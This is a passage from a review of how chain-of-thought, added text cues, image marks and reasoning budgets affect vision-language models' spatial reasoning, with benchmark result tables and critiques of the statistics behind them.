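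Cues raised accuracy by up to 9.6 points over the plain prompt. Raw depths and angles lowered accuracy for most models, by up to 9.2 points, but the same information in words usually helped. When the software supplies the word "closer", the model doesn't have to compare the depths itself. The form of the information also mattered in the scene-graph tests, where a depth map barely changed Llama 4 Scout's accuracy on depth questions. Akasaka and Han don't report how often the software's statements were right, so how much the model itself contributed is unknown.

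No cue was best for every model and benchmark. On *Visual Spatial Reasoning*, Qwen gained most from depth, LLaVA from facing direction and BLIP-3 from left/right. On EmbSpatial, the best cues were above/below for Qwen, overlap for LLaVA and left/right again for BLIP-3. The 9.6-point gain is the best result among many combinations, so someone who had to choose a cue before seeing scores should expect a smaller gain.

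Accuracy peaked with a single cue, dropped noticeably at about five and never recovered. Akasaka and Han attribute this to overload. However, they added the cues from most to least effective, so the weakest came last, and the harmful raw numbers were probably near the end. The drop may therefore come more from bad cues than from the number of cues. Adding the cues in random order would help separate the two explanations.

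Akasaka and Han also tried instructions to reason step by step over the supplied information, which raised accuracy on EmbSpatial by up to 12.2 points and lowered it on *Visual Spatial Reasoning* by up to 2.0. They conclude that chain-of-thought helps only when the model has precise, unambiguous facts to start from. Their evidence is mainly qualitative, with one example of a teddy bear whose side depends on the frame of reference and one of a cat on an umbrella, where the frame doesn't matter. The two benchmarks also differ in other ways, such as clutter. A direct test would add errors to the cues at several rates and find the rate at which reasoning starts to lower accuracy.

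### Dots, numbers and arrows on the picture

Information can also go into the image itself. In Set-of-Mark prompting, a segmentation program divides a photograph into regions and software prints a number on each, so a question or answer can refer to "9" instead of "the laptop on the right". To avoid putting a number on the wrong object, the software starts with the smallest regions, excludes their area from the larger ones, and places each number as far as possible from its region's edge.

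Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V*, tested the method by pasting marked images into ChatGPT, mostly 100 per task. With the marks, GPT-4V beat a specialised model at picking out the region that a phrase describes. Such tasks mostly test whether a model can find an object, and the segmentation program had already drawn the candidate regions. Of the models tested, only GPT-4V could make good use of the numbered marks.

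A dot grid can be added to an image without segmenting it. In *Scaffolding Coordinates to Promote Vision-Language Coordination in Large Multi-Modal Models*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2024) drew a 6-by-6 grid of dots over each image, labelled each dot with its row and column, and gave GPT-4V both the marked image and the original. The prompt told the model to give the nearest coordinates whenever it mentioned a key object. In one photograph, GPT-4V placed a bench between (3, 2) and (6, 4) and a potted plant between (3, 6) and (6, 6). The second number increases from left to right, so the bench is on the left. With step-by-step reasoning alone, GPT-4V had put the bench on the right.

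The table shows its accuracy, in per cent, on the three spatial benchmarks they used.

| Benchmark | Questions | Plain prompt | Step by step | Dot grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MME, object positions | 60 | 51.7 | 51.7 | 75.0 |
| *Visual Spatial Reasoning* | 200 | 67.8 | 70.4 | 74.4 |
| EgoThink, spatial questions | 50 | 66.0 | 74.0 | 76.0 |

On the first benchmark, the model answered 14 more questions correctly with the dots than with step-by-step reasoning, which is unlikely to be luck. The other two leads over step-by-step reasoning are small enough to be due to chance, and the EgoThink lead is a single question. The dots are in the same places on every photograph, so they work like a ruler and add no information about the scene. Some of the gain may come from the prompt's wording, which makes the model state a position for each object before comparing them.

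Numbered regions don't always help newer models. *Graph-of-Mark* (Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues, 2026) retested them on three open models and added arrows between related objects, with or without the relation written on the arrow. Software identified the relations by comparing the centres of the objects' boxes and their estimated depths. The figures below are accuracies in per cent on GQA, which has many questions about relations, and VQAv1, a more general test.

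| Model and benchmark | No marks | Numbered regions | Numbers and arrows | Numbers, arrows and relation words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, GQA | 56.2 | 56.9 | 60.3 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GQA | 61.6 | 61.8 | 61.9 | 65.0 |
| LlamaV-o1 11B, GQA | 60.2 | 62.0 | 62.5 | 65.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B, VQAv1 | 64.3 | 63.8 | 71.5 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, VQAv1 | 77.7 | 65.4 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| LlamaV-o1 11B, VQAv1 | 75.3 | 72.8 | 77.9 | 83.2 |

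Adding numbered regions to the images lowered Qwen's score on VQAv1 by 12 points. Frisoni and colleagues observed that the model often referred to the wrong region, but it did just as badly with coloured regions that had no numbers (65.2%), so the colouring may have hidden details needed to answer the questions.

Arrows alone barely helped Qwen. It improved only when relation words were added, and those words can come close to answering the question. If the question is whether a potted plant is below an oven, an arrow from the plant to the oven labelled "above" answers it. The paper's text calls a version without relation words the best for such questions, but its results table shows the opposite. As with the text cues, adding more marks did not always help. They worked best with 3 to 10 objects and 4 to 16 relations, and marks beyond that added noise.

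Marks can also show which object a question is about. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Context?* (2025) asks about objects seen in different video frames, and models did significantly better when those objects were marked in the frames.

The clearest evidence that marks can uncover ability comes from SPaRC, a set of grid puzzles in which the model must trace a path from start to exit while obeying rules set by symbols on the board. In *Is Visual Prompting All You Need?*, Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues (2026) added marks to these puzzles in stages: labels for the start and exit, row and column numbers, coordinates in every cell, and finally words in place of the symbols.

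On 500 puzzles, Qwen3.5-397B scored 14.4% on the original board and 48.4% on the fully marked one. Gemma 4 31B rose from 2.2% to 26.2%. Qwen scored 38.0% on a text version of the puzzle, less than on the fully marked picture. The marks do not show the right path, so Qwen must have been able to plan some of the routes it got wrong on the original board. There it mistook 65% of the gaps in the grid lines for ordinary path, while on the fully marked board it recognised every gap.

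The marks helped less with planning. Mistakes with the rules remained common, and accuracy still fell steadily as the puzzles got harder. Gemma 3 27B and Mistral Small 3.2 stayed below 1% whatever marks Kaesberg and colleagues drew on the board. The marks came from the benchmark's own records and contained no errors, which software working from a photograph can't guarantee.

### A familiar object as a ruler

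A dot grid gives positions within the picture, but to estimate a distance in metres the model also needs something of known size. *Reasoning Paths with Reference Objects Elicit Quantitative Spatial Reasoning* (Liao, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4o sometimes used a reference object without being told to. When asked for the height of a stack of towels, it assumed the kitchen counter was 36 inches high, judged the stack to be a third of that, and answered 12 inches.

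GPT-4o reasoned from reference objects in 54 of 231 answers and was right in 83% of them, compared with 64% of the others. An estimate counted as right if it was between half and twice the true value. The comparison is observational, and photographs with a useful reference object, such as a counter or door, may be easier. So Liao and colleagues tested a prompt that asks the model to think step by step and "start by finding good reference objects". They gave the Gemini models a longer version with four steps. The table shows success rates, in per cent, averaged over indoor scans and new photographs with distances that the researchers measured by hand.

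| Model | Plain prompt | Step by step | Reference objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.8 | 3.6 | 48.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.4 | 22.3 | 45.6 |
| GPT-4V | 23.5 | 51.5 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4o | 65.2 | 65.0 | 67.3 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro gained 48 points, largely because it began giving estimates, which it had consistently refused to do with the plain prompt. GPT-4V got nearly all of its gain from plain step-by-step reasoning, and GPT-4o hardly changed. Most of the evidence that reference objects themselves help comes from Gemini 1.5 Flash, which gained 22 points although plain reasoning did nothing for it. The open model LLaVA-1.6-34B lost 9 points on the scans and gained 8 on the new photographs. All these models are now obsolete.

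Unlike the cues from vision software, this prompt adds no measurement, since the counter's height comes from the model's general knowledge.

### Four views of one room

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Space or Not*, tested much newer models with and without true measurements. Each of their 1,000 questions shows four pictures of a computer-generated room from different positions, and the model has to pick the one that shows the room after a single change. An object may have moved, turned, vanished, changed its appearance or swapped places with another, or the whole room may be mirrored. The standard prompt already includes "Reason step by step", so the baseline is chain-of-thought.

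People chose correctly 83.3% of the time, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra Pro, did so 39.7% of the time. The other five models scored between 14% and 24%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because unchanged views often look wrong. A basketball, for instance, may be missing from a picture only because it is out of frame. Astra Pro found 92% of the swaps but only 7% of the rotated objects, of which people found 76%.

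The researchers then varied the prompt on 100 of the questions. The last column counts a correct choice only if the model supported it with a real difference between the pictures that was enough to justify the choice.

| What the prompt adds | Correct choice | Correct, with a valid reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original answers) | 24% | 12% |
| A strategy for comparing views | 40% | 23% |
| The strategy, plus a request to describe the room first | 37% | 29% |
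| A list of the six kinds of change | 44% | 32% |
| The strategy and the list | 48% | 34% |
| An instruction to reconstruct the room in 3D | 47% | 34% |
| The strategy and the true camera data | 61% | 48% |

The first row is a poor baseline because the researchers chose the questions so that exactly 24 of Astra Pro's original answers were right. Judging by its scores for each kind of change on the full benchmark, Astra Pro would have scored about 54% on an ordinary sample with the same mix of changes. Some of the wrong answers were probably bad luck, so repeating the original prompt might well have raised the score. Nobody ran that control, so some or all of the gains from the text prompts and the reconstruction could come from asking again.

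The other rows are fresh runs, so comparisons between them are fairer. Describing the room first, much like writing a scene graph, produced three fewer correct choices and six more valid reasons than the strategy alone, but chance could explain both differences. In the reconstruction run, GPT-6 Astra used its highest reasoning effort and wrote its own code without any ready-made reconstruction model, so its 3D layout contained only its own estimates. It found 3 of the 20 moved objects.

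Adding the camera data to the strategy raised the score by 21 points, too large a gain to attribute to chance. The data include each camera's position, direction and lens settings but not the room's contents, so they can't reveal the answer. On moved objects, the number of correct choices rose from 4 of 20 to 14, and all 14 had valid reasons. Astra Pro evidently struggles to work out how the camera moved from the pictures alone, which it must do to tell a moved object from a moved viewpoint. Rotated objects remained hard even with the camera data, with 7 of 18 correct.

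Better pictures can also help. In an earlier test on a different 100 questions, Cao, Xu and colleagues replaced the most misleading view with a clear frontal one. Astra Pro's accuracy on moved objects rose from below 30% to above 60%, and every other model's accuracy at least doubled.

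## Which relations in pictures gain most, and which stay confused?

On the photographs in RocketScience, step-by-step reasoning helped most with left and right and with the order of objects, and least with depth and nearness. A second benchmark, SpatiaLab, seems to contradict that ranking, but it has too few questions to be conclusive. Models often give the same answer whichever of two objects a question is about, and many questions don't specify whose left or right they mean. Both problems affect several relations.

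### Gains by relation on RocketScience

The table shows Hoehing and colleagues' group scores (the share of pairs with all four questions right) for each relation, first with the direct prompt and then with the CoT prompt. The pair counts are the ones that fit the printed scores, and some pairs count towards two relations.

| Relation | Pairs | GPT-4o | Gain | Llama 4 Maverick | Gain | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
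| Left/right | 75 | 0.08 → 0.44 | +0.36 | 0.17 → 0.53 | +0.36 | 0.96 |
| Order | 60 | 0.07 → 0.52 | +0.45 | 0.15 → 0.45 | +0.30 | 0.92 |
| Above/below | 53 | 0.40 → 0.68 | +0.28 | 0.23 → 0.42 | +0.19 | 0.98 |
| Depth | 38 | 0.24 → 0.39 | +0.15 | 0.05 → 0.21 | +0.16 | 0.95 |
| Proximity | 25 | 0.40 → 0.56 | +0.16 | 0.52 → 0.64 | +0.12 | 1.00 |
| Absolute position | 5 | 0.00 → 0.60 | +0.60 | 0.40 → 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.80 |

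Each model gained 27 pairs on left/right, far too many to be luck. The proximity gains were only four and three pairs, so reasoning may not have helped there at all. Absolute position has too few pairs to draw any conclusion.

The ranking partly reflects the models' starting scores. With the direct prompt, both models did very badly on left/right and order, which left the most room to improve. GPT-4o already got 40% of the above/below and proximity pairs right.

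GPT-4o's overall gain from reasoning on depth was small mainly because reasoning helped less when the model had to choose between two photographs. On those questions, the share of depth pairs with both answers right rose only from 0.42 to 0.55, while the left/right share rose from 0.27 to 0.63. When GPT-4o had to choose the caption that fits a photograph, the depth share rose from 0.39 to 0.74, much like the left/right share (0.35 to 0.72), so it could often judge depth within one photograph. Llama did poorly on both kinds of depth question even with reasoning. It got both caption questions right for 37% of the pairs, where guessing would give 25%.

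The reasoning model o4-mini did much better on depth, scoring 0.89. Its weakest relation was proximity, at 0.68, and the small reasoning model GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking scored only 0.40 on it. Proximity captions include "The scissors are close to the door" and "The scissors are far from the door". Hoehing and colleagues argue that the alternative offered in each question settles what "close" means. That works when the model compares two photographs, but when it sees one photograph with two captions, it has no second distance to compare. Still, people got every proximity pair right, so the captions can't be very ambiguous.

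### SpatiaLab and the case for orientation

*SpatiaLab* has 1,400 questions about cluttered real-world pictures, in six categories with five kinds of question each. It tests CoT prompting on a sample of 150, with five questions of each kind and so 25 per category, using InternVL3-78B and Gemini 2.5 Flash in both multiple-choice and open-ended formats. It also tests self-reflection, in which the model is given its own reasoning and answer and told to correct any mistakes.

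Each cell gives accuracy in per cent with the direct prompt, CoT, and CoT with self-reflection, in that order. One question is worth 4 points.

| Category | InternVL3, multiple choice | InternVL3, open | Gemini, multiple choice | Gemini, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D geometry | 52 → 52 → 56 | 28 → 28 → 20 | 48 → 20 → 52 | 60 → 28 → 24 |
| Depth and occlusion | 60 → 60 → 44 | 16 → 12 → 16 | 48 → 28 → 52 | 40 → 16 → 16 |
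| Orientation | 60 → 64 → 64 | 24 → 28 → 32 | 56 → 24 → 48 | 0 → 32 → 36 |
| Relative positioning | 80 → 72 → 64 | 44 → 56 → 28 | 60 → 36 → 72 | 50 → 32 → 32 |
| Size and scale | 56 → 44 → 56 | 28 → 20 → 12 | 48 → 60 → 56 | 25 → 8 → 12 |
| Navigation | 64 → 64 → 56 | 48 → 40 → 24 | 68 → 52 → 64 | 40 → 28 → 28 |
| All | 62.0 → 59.3 → 56.7 | 31.3 → 30.7 → 22.0 | 54.7 → 36.7 → 57.3 | 38.2 → 24.0 → 24.7 |

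The paper concludes that CoT reliably helps only with orientation, but the results hardly support that. With CoT, InternVL3 answered just one more orientation question correctly in each format, and Gemini answered eight fewer correctly in the multiple-choice format.

Gemini's 32-point gain on open-ended orientation questions is measured from a faulty baseline of zero. The overall score with the direct prompt, 38.24%, is impossible on 150 questions but matches 13 out of 34, so most of the direct answers were probably missing from the count. On the full benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 31.7% of the open-ended orientation questions right with the direct prompt, so its 32% with CoT is no improvement.

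The same doubt applies to the paper's structured method, SpatiOXolver, in which Gemini describes the picture, lists the objects and their attributes, writes out the relations, and then answers from the combined list. The paper reports that SpatiOXolver raised open-ended accuracy by 36 points on orientation but lowered it by 24 on depth and occlusion and by 12 on navigation. If those changes are measured from the same baseline, the orientation gain is again mostly an artefact. In the multiple-choice format, the orientation gain was 8 points, or two questions.

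In the multiple-choice format, self-reflection left Gemini only 2.7 points above its direct-answer score. It added 20.7 points to the CoT score, but most of that gain recovered what the CoT prompt had lost. Some of the loss may have been due to formatting, since the CoT prompt required the option number inside a pair of tags and the second pass gave the model another chance to supply it. InternVL3 got worse with self-reflection in both formats. On open-ended relative positioning it fell from 56% to 28%, a difference of seven questions. When a model has misread a picture, rereading its own reasoning gives it little basis for correcting the mistake.

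### Why the two patterns need not conflict

SpatiaLab and RocketScience use similar words for different things. SpatiaLab's orientation category includes questions about how an object has been rotated, while RocketScience's left/right questions are closer to SpatiaLab's relative positioning category. With reasoning, InternVL3 lost two relative positioning questions in one format and gained three in the other. The category has 25 questions, so the standard error of a score is close to 10 points, and the test could miss a moderate gain from reasoning.

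An average SpatiaLab picture contains about 21 objects, 12 of them partly out of view, whereas most RocketScience photographs show a few objects clearly. GPT-4o could nearly always locate the objects in RocketScience, but in a crowded picture it may pick out the wrong object, and then reasoning about the relation won't help.

Other results suggest that a category's name is a poor guide to its difficulty. *LRR-Bench* (2025) found no reasoning strategy that was best across all its spatial tasks. When GPT-4o reasoned before answering, it scored 85% on depth, its best task in that benchmark, and 2% on how the camera had moved. On RocketScience, depth was one of its worst tasks.

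### The same answer for both objects

If a photograph shows a mug to the left of a laptop, a model should answer "left" when asked where the mug is relative to the laptop, and "right" when asked where the laptop is relative to the mug. Swapping the objects in the question is an easy way to catch errors without knowing the correct answer, because a model that answers "left" both times must be wrong once.

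In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran this check on InternVL3-2B and two versions of Qwen2.5-VL, all small open models. (This is a different group from Cui, Prakash and colleagues, who studied spatial variable binding.) In 64% to 93% of the left/right and up/down errors, depending on the model and the axis, the model gave the same relation even after the swap changed which object the question was about.

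One cause of confusion is that models favor a default answer. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered "left" to 71.0% of the left/right questions in CV-Bench, although "left" was correct for only 47.8%. Its wrong answers matched those it gave for a blank picture 93% of the time, compared with 63% for its right answers. "Left" is always the first option in that benchmark, so we can't tell from these figures whether the model favors the word or the first option. Larger models have shown this bias too. *Exploring the Use of VLMs for Navigation Assistance for People with Blindness* (2026) found that GPT-4V and Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned towards "left" when asked which of two chairs was closer.

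The default doesn't explain every repeated answer. In InternVL3-2B, wrong answers matched the blank-picture answer no more often than right ones did. The swap check can't tell us which of these other causes is at work:

- The model sees the arrangement correctly but attaches the relation to the wrong object.
- The model fails to find one of the objects.
- The model ignores the second object and answers from where the first one lies in the picture. If the mug and the laptop are both in the left half of the photograph, it says "left" for each of them.

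Cui, Yang and colleagues have better evidence that the direction itself reaches the model. A vision encoder gives each patch of a picture a code for its row and column. The researchers mirrored only the column codes and left the pixels unchanged. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-4B and InternVL3-2B then gave the same answer as for a mirrored photograph on 84% to 93% of the CV-Bench left/right questions. Before the change, their answers matched those for the mirrored photograph only 6% to 20% of the time.

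When a test has only two options, any disturbance that changes an answer produces the opposite one, and shifting the codes by half the picture's width also changed about 80% of the answers. A four-option test is more convincing because the wrong answer could have been "on" or "under". Mirroring the codes flipped 72% to 95% of the correct left/right answers to the opposite side. Removing the column codes lowered left/right accuracy to about 50%, no better than guessing, but barely affected up/down accuracy.

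The four-option test uses photographs of the same objects in different arrangements, taken from *What's "up" with vision-language models?* by Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023). They found that all 18 models they tested did poorly, and that popular training sets contained little reliable language about space. Small models have since improved a great deal. The four small models in the 2026 study correctly answered 85% to 99% of the left/right questions on these photographs and 72% to 93% of those on CV-Bench.

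None of these models wrote any reasoning, because the researchers took whichever option letter had the highest probability. But the finding suggests why reasoning helped so much with left and right on RocketScience. A model that writes "the mug is on the left, the laptop is on the right" has tied each position to an object before it answers. The bidirectional prompt of Wu, Liu and He, which makes the model state the reversed relation first, may work for a similar reason. Writing out the steps doesn't always prevent mistakes, as Gemma-3-4b showed when it mixed up the bird and the giraffe. Neither study tested this explanation directly by running the swap check with and without reasoning and counting the repeated answers.

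### Whose left?

Some questions about left and right have two defensible answers, and reasoning can make a model confident in the wrong one. In an example from Akasaka and Han, a teddy bear is to the right of a cat from the camera's viewpoint but to the left from the cat's own. Given step-by-step instructions, the model determined that the bear was on the right and therefore rejected "left".

The inference is valid only if both statements use the same frame of reference. *Visual Spatial Reasoning* accepts either viewpoint, so "left" is a true description of that picture. In its first step, the model used the camera's viewpoint without mentioning that there was another, and every later step followed correctly from the first. In Akasaka and Han's second example, a cat is on top of an umbrella, which is true from any viewpoint, and the same kind of reasoning led to the right answer.

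These two pictures were hand-picked, so they show how reasoning can do harm but not how often. On *Visual Spatial Reasoning*, the reasoning instructions lowered scores by at most 2 points. This small average loss could still hide larger ones on the ambiguous questions, because many of the dataset's 66 relations, such as "inside", don't depend on viewpoint.

An obvious remedy is to name the viewpoint in the prompt. Lee, Zhang and colleagues tested this on nine models from 2023 and 2024. They moved a basketball in steps of 10 degrees around a car, or another object with a clear front, and added a woman facing right. Then they asked yes/no questions, such as whether the ball was to the left of the car. When the question didn't specify a viewpoint, all the models with a clear preference judged from the camera's viewpoint.

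When the prompt named a viewpoint other than the camera's, accuracy dropped to about chance. GPT-4o scored 78% from the camera's viewpoint but averaged about 51% from the car's and the woman's. Naming the viewpoint made the question unambiguous, but these models couldn't work out the scene from that viewpoint. They answered directly, so the study doesn't show whether written steps would have helped. The coloured-cube method of Lee, Je and colleagues avoided the problem by having software convert the scene to the new viewpoint.

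The models also handled left and right better than front and behind, even from the camera's viewpoint. One likely reason is that "behind" has a second ambiguity, since English and Hausa speakers disagree about which side of a ball is its front. GPT-4o's answers became much less reliable when one ball was directly behind the other, where the two conventions disagree most. Lee, Zhang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o the questions in 109 languages, using machine translation. GPT-4o still followed the English convention in Tamil and Hausa, whose speakers have their own conventions.

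### One picture, eight wordings

A model's score on a relation also depends on how the question is phrased. Khemlani, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Vision language models are unreliable at trivial spatial cognition*, made TableTest, a set of 4,032 computer-drawn pictures showing every pairing of 64 objects side by side on a table. They asked about left and right in eight ways. In a control condition, two sentences describing the table replaced the picture. The results table gives accuracy in per cent, with A and B standing for the objects.

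| What the prompt asks | Llama 3.2 11B | Idefics2 8B | Llama 3.2 11B, words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or false: A is to the left of B | 86 | 95 | 99 |
| Choose a true statement out of four | 86 | 84 | 93 |
| Choose a false statement out of four | 44 | 43 | 85 |
| Is A to the left of or to the right of B? | 98 | 85 | 98 |
| The same, with "inside of" as a third option | 97 | 90 | 87 |
| Fill in both objects: "The … is to the left of the …" | 26 | 39 | 96 |
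| Fill in one object: "The … is on the left side of the table" | 88 | 89 | 98 |
| Fill in the relation: "A is to the … of B" | 74 | 84 | 93 |

Llama's accuracy on the same pictures ranged from 26% to 98%, depending on the prompt. Some of the low scores reflect difficulty with the prompt rather than with seeing the arrangement. Choosing a false statement requires handling a negation, and filling in both objects requires naming them in the right order and format. Still, Llama got 96% on the two-blank prompt when given a text description of the scene, so it could do the task. A third model, InstructBLIP, did no better than guessing on most prompts.

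Smaller changes mattered too. Khemlani and colleagues varied the order of the objects and of the options in the fourth prompt. A was always the object on the left, and the figures are averages over the three models:

| Object asked about | Option named first | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | left (correct) | 89% |
| A | right (wrong) | 66% |
| B | right (correct) | 88% |
| B | left (wrong) | 70% |

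The models did about 20 points better when the correct relation came first, which looks like a bias toward the first option. Khemlani and colleagues tested this by putting "inside of" first, expecting more errors, but accuracy didn't drop. The bias may still exist, since a model could skip a plainly wrong option and take the first plausible one. Llama showed no such effect. The true/false prompt revealed another bias, with the models recognising 88% of true statements but only 66% of false ones.

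The three models are old and small, and Khemlani and colleagues didn't test CoT prompting. But the 20-point swing from reordering two options is several times larger than most CoT effects measured on ordinary multiple-choice questions about pictures. Most studies compare one direct prompt with one CoT prompt, so a gain on a single relation may partly reflect the choice of wording. Testing several wordings per condition, with the options and objects in both orders, would show how much.

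### The evidence for each relation

The table combines these results with the structured-prompt tests from earlier sections. Gains on RocketScience are in group score, and all other changes are in percentage points of accuracy.

| Relation | Effect of CoT prompting | Effect of structure | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left/right, camera's viewpoint | +0.36 for two models on RocketScience; small on most other tests | Scene graphs added 10 to 20 points for two models on left/right and above/below combined, and cost a small model 15 | Moderate. The direction is plausible, but the size depends on the test |
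| Left/right, another viewpoint | Little tested; can turn an ambiguity into a wrong answer | Redrawing the scene with software added 38 to 46 points | Strong for the software, weak for prompts alone |
| Above/below | +0.28 and +0.19 on RocketScience; −17 for Gemma-3-4b | Same combined scene-graph test as for left/right | Mixed. The effect differs by model |
| Order of objects | +0.45 and +0.30 on RocketScience | Not tested separately | One benchmark, two models |
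| Depth | About +0.15 on RocketScience | Scene graphs added 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and nothing for Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Weak to moderate |
| Nearness and distance | +0.16 and +0.12 on RocketScience, or four and three pairs | Large scene-graph gains from suspiciously low baselines; maps helped some models | Weak |
| Orientation | Gains of one question in SpatiaLab, and a loss of eight | Redrawing the scene with software added 13 to 45 points | Weak for CoT, moderate for the software |
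| Touching and containing | Little tested in pictures; −4 to +2 for shapes given as coordinates | Not tested in pictures | Weak |

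## Do models trained to reason still need these prompts?

Comparing direct answers with chain-of-thought is less informative for the leading models of 2026, because they usually reason before answering under either prompt. Cai and colleagues found that, across their eight spatial benchmarks, GPT-5 used an average of 1,359 tokens on internal reasoning per answer and showed the user only 104. Grok 4 used 7,666 and showed 173. For such models, the choice that matters is how much they reason, which providers let users set through an effort level or a token budget.

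A comparison by Cai and colleagues showed no sign that structured prompts generally help models that already reason. They tested the OmniSpatial benchmark's prompt, which guides the model through its reasoning, against their own plain step-by-step prompt on about 1,500 questions. GPT-5 scored 59.9% with the guided prompt and 58.3% with the plain one, but the other five commercial reasoning models scored 0.7 to 4.2 points lower with the guided prompt. Most of these differences could be due to chance. The lack of a general gain fits Kocour and colleagues' finding that GPT-6 Astra did no better when it had its own list of a room's objects.

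### What more thinking buys

Cai and colleagues also ran GPT-5 at four effort settings on 118 questions from SpatialViz-Bench, the test of rotation, folding and block counting.

| Effort | Correct answers | Accuracy | Reasoning tokens, average | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 57 | 48.3% | 0 | 12 s |
| Low | 64 | 54.2% | 1,899 | 54 s |
| Medium | 67 | 56.8% | 5,860 | 140 s |
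| High | 62 | 52.5% | 8,567 | 305 s |

Each score has a standard error of almost 5 points, so the differences between neighbouring settings could be due to chance. The score drops at high effort because GPT-5 ran past 15 minutes or hit the token limit on 28 questions, which counted as wrong. It got 69% of the other 90 right, but those were probably the easier ones. The minimal setting uses no internal tokens, but the researchers' standard prompt still asks for written steps, so it is not a clean "no reasoning" baseline.

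Other models also hit their token limits. Grok 4 did so on more than 300 of the 1,180 questions in the full SpatialViz-Bench and scored 19%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

Four other benchmarks have scores for the same model with less and more thinking. *ViSTR-Bench* (2026) asks about scenes in motion, and *SpatialTree* (2025) covers abilities from perception to planning. *PlanarBench* (2026) has a model draw a network of points and lines so that no lines cross. *FlowBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows a model one picture, describes a movement that hasn't happened, such as sliding a cup 10 cm to the right, and asks how the scene would look afterwards. Scores are in per cent, except for *PlanarBench*, where they are out of 199.

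| Test | Model | Less thinking | More thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ViSTR-Bench* | GPT-5.4 | 56.1 | 62.0 |
| *ViSTR-Bench* | Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.4 | 54.7 |
| *SpatialTree* | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.4 | 50.1 |
| *SpatialTree* | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.8 | 39.0 |
| *PlanarBench* | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 39.5 | 95.5 |
| *PlanarBench* | GPT-5 | 124.5 | 124.0 |
| *FlowBench*, tabletop photographs | GPT-6 Astra | 88.4 | 89.9 |
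| *FlowBench*, tabletop photographs | Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.3 | 88.9 |
| *FlowBench*, simulated rooms | GPT-6 Astra | 54.6 | 60.2 |

The size of the gain from more reasoning depends on the baseline. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was tested with no thinking and with 32,000 tokens of it, whereas GPT-5 was tested only at its default medium effort and at high effort. The two newest models each answered about eight more questions correctly on the tabletop photographs, which could be chance. On simulated rooms, GPT-6 Astra answered 20 more questions correctly at maximum effort than at low, and 12 of those 20 were about how many objects lie near another object.

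Extra thinking also stops improving scores after a point. Vira and Harris (2026), in *Spatial Competence Benchmark*, capped the tokens two models could write on 75 problems in geometry and topology. GPT-5.2 scored 4% with a cap of 1,024 tokens, 76% with 32,768 and 73% with 65,536. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 12% to 55% and then stayed flat. The cap covers the answer as well as the reasoning, so part of the early rise probably comes from having room to finish. In *From Where Things Are to What They Are For* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro levelled off much sooner, at about 2,000 tokens.

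### Which tasks gain from thinking

*OVO-S-Bench* (2026) compares nine models on streaming video with thinking on and off. Thinking raised scores by an average of 3.9 points on questions that combine several frames, with eight of the nine models improving. It lowered scores by an average of 1.0 point on questions about the current view, with six of the nine doing worse. This resembles the split between scenes described in words and single photographs, because combining frames requires more reasoning after the model has seen the images.

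But thinking sometimes improves perception. On *SpatialTree*, it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for locating things from 47.0 to 61.6 and its score for relations from 33.2 to 44.4, though its orientation score fell from 48.5 to 47.9. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern, with a larger loss on orientation.

*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* tested twelve open-weight models on objects made of blocks. Thinking raised their scores by an average of 13.9 points when they counted an object's colours, which a model can do by listing them, but made them worse at counting its blocks. When the researchers increased the thinking budget for Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, colour-counting scores rose from 49.0% with no thinking to 59.2% at 2,048 tokens and then levelled off, while block-counting scores fell from 37.4% to 19.8% at 4,096 tokens.

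Of 44 reasoning traces that ended in a wrong answer, 42 contained a misreading of the picture, and the models often built on it. The thinking runs also used prompts that broke each task into steps, so the test can't separate the effect of thinking from that of the prompts. Block counting remained poor even with both. Gemini 3 Pro had a similar weakness in *Thinking in Structures* (2026), where it did better on most tasks at the high thinking setting than at the low one, but worse on volume.

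### Right answers with weak reasoning

Higher accuracy does not necessarily mean better reasoning. In *From Hallucination to Grounding* (2026), larger thinking budgets clearly raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mini but barely raised their consistency scores.

Sousa, de Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *SpatialChain*, checked the reasoning itself. They tested seven existing models and two versions of Qwen3-VL that they had fine-tuned, all with thinking on. The models answered 899 questions, almost all yes/no, about GQA photographs for which people had already written scene graphs. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared each model's written reasoning with the scene graph and scored it from 0 to 1. The last column below shows the paper's "shortcut rate", the share of correct answers whose reasoning scored 0.5 or less. All figures are in per cent.

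| System | Accuracy | When the answer is "yes" | When the answer is "no" | Shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned | 85.0 | 92.8 | 71.7 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, fine-tuned | 82.2 | 91.3 | 66.6 | 19.4 |
| GLM-4.1-9B | 81.3 | 80.4 | 83.0 | 45.3 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 81.3 | 87.3 | 71.1 | 58.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.9 | 87.6 | 66.6 | 39.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 79.3 | 86.6 | 66.9 | 47.3 |
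| Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.9 | 80.6 | 76.0 | 26.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 78.4 | 77.7 | 79.6 | 26.4 |
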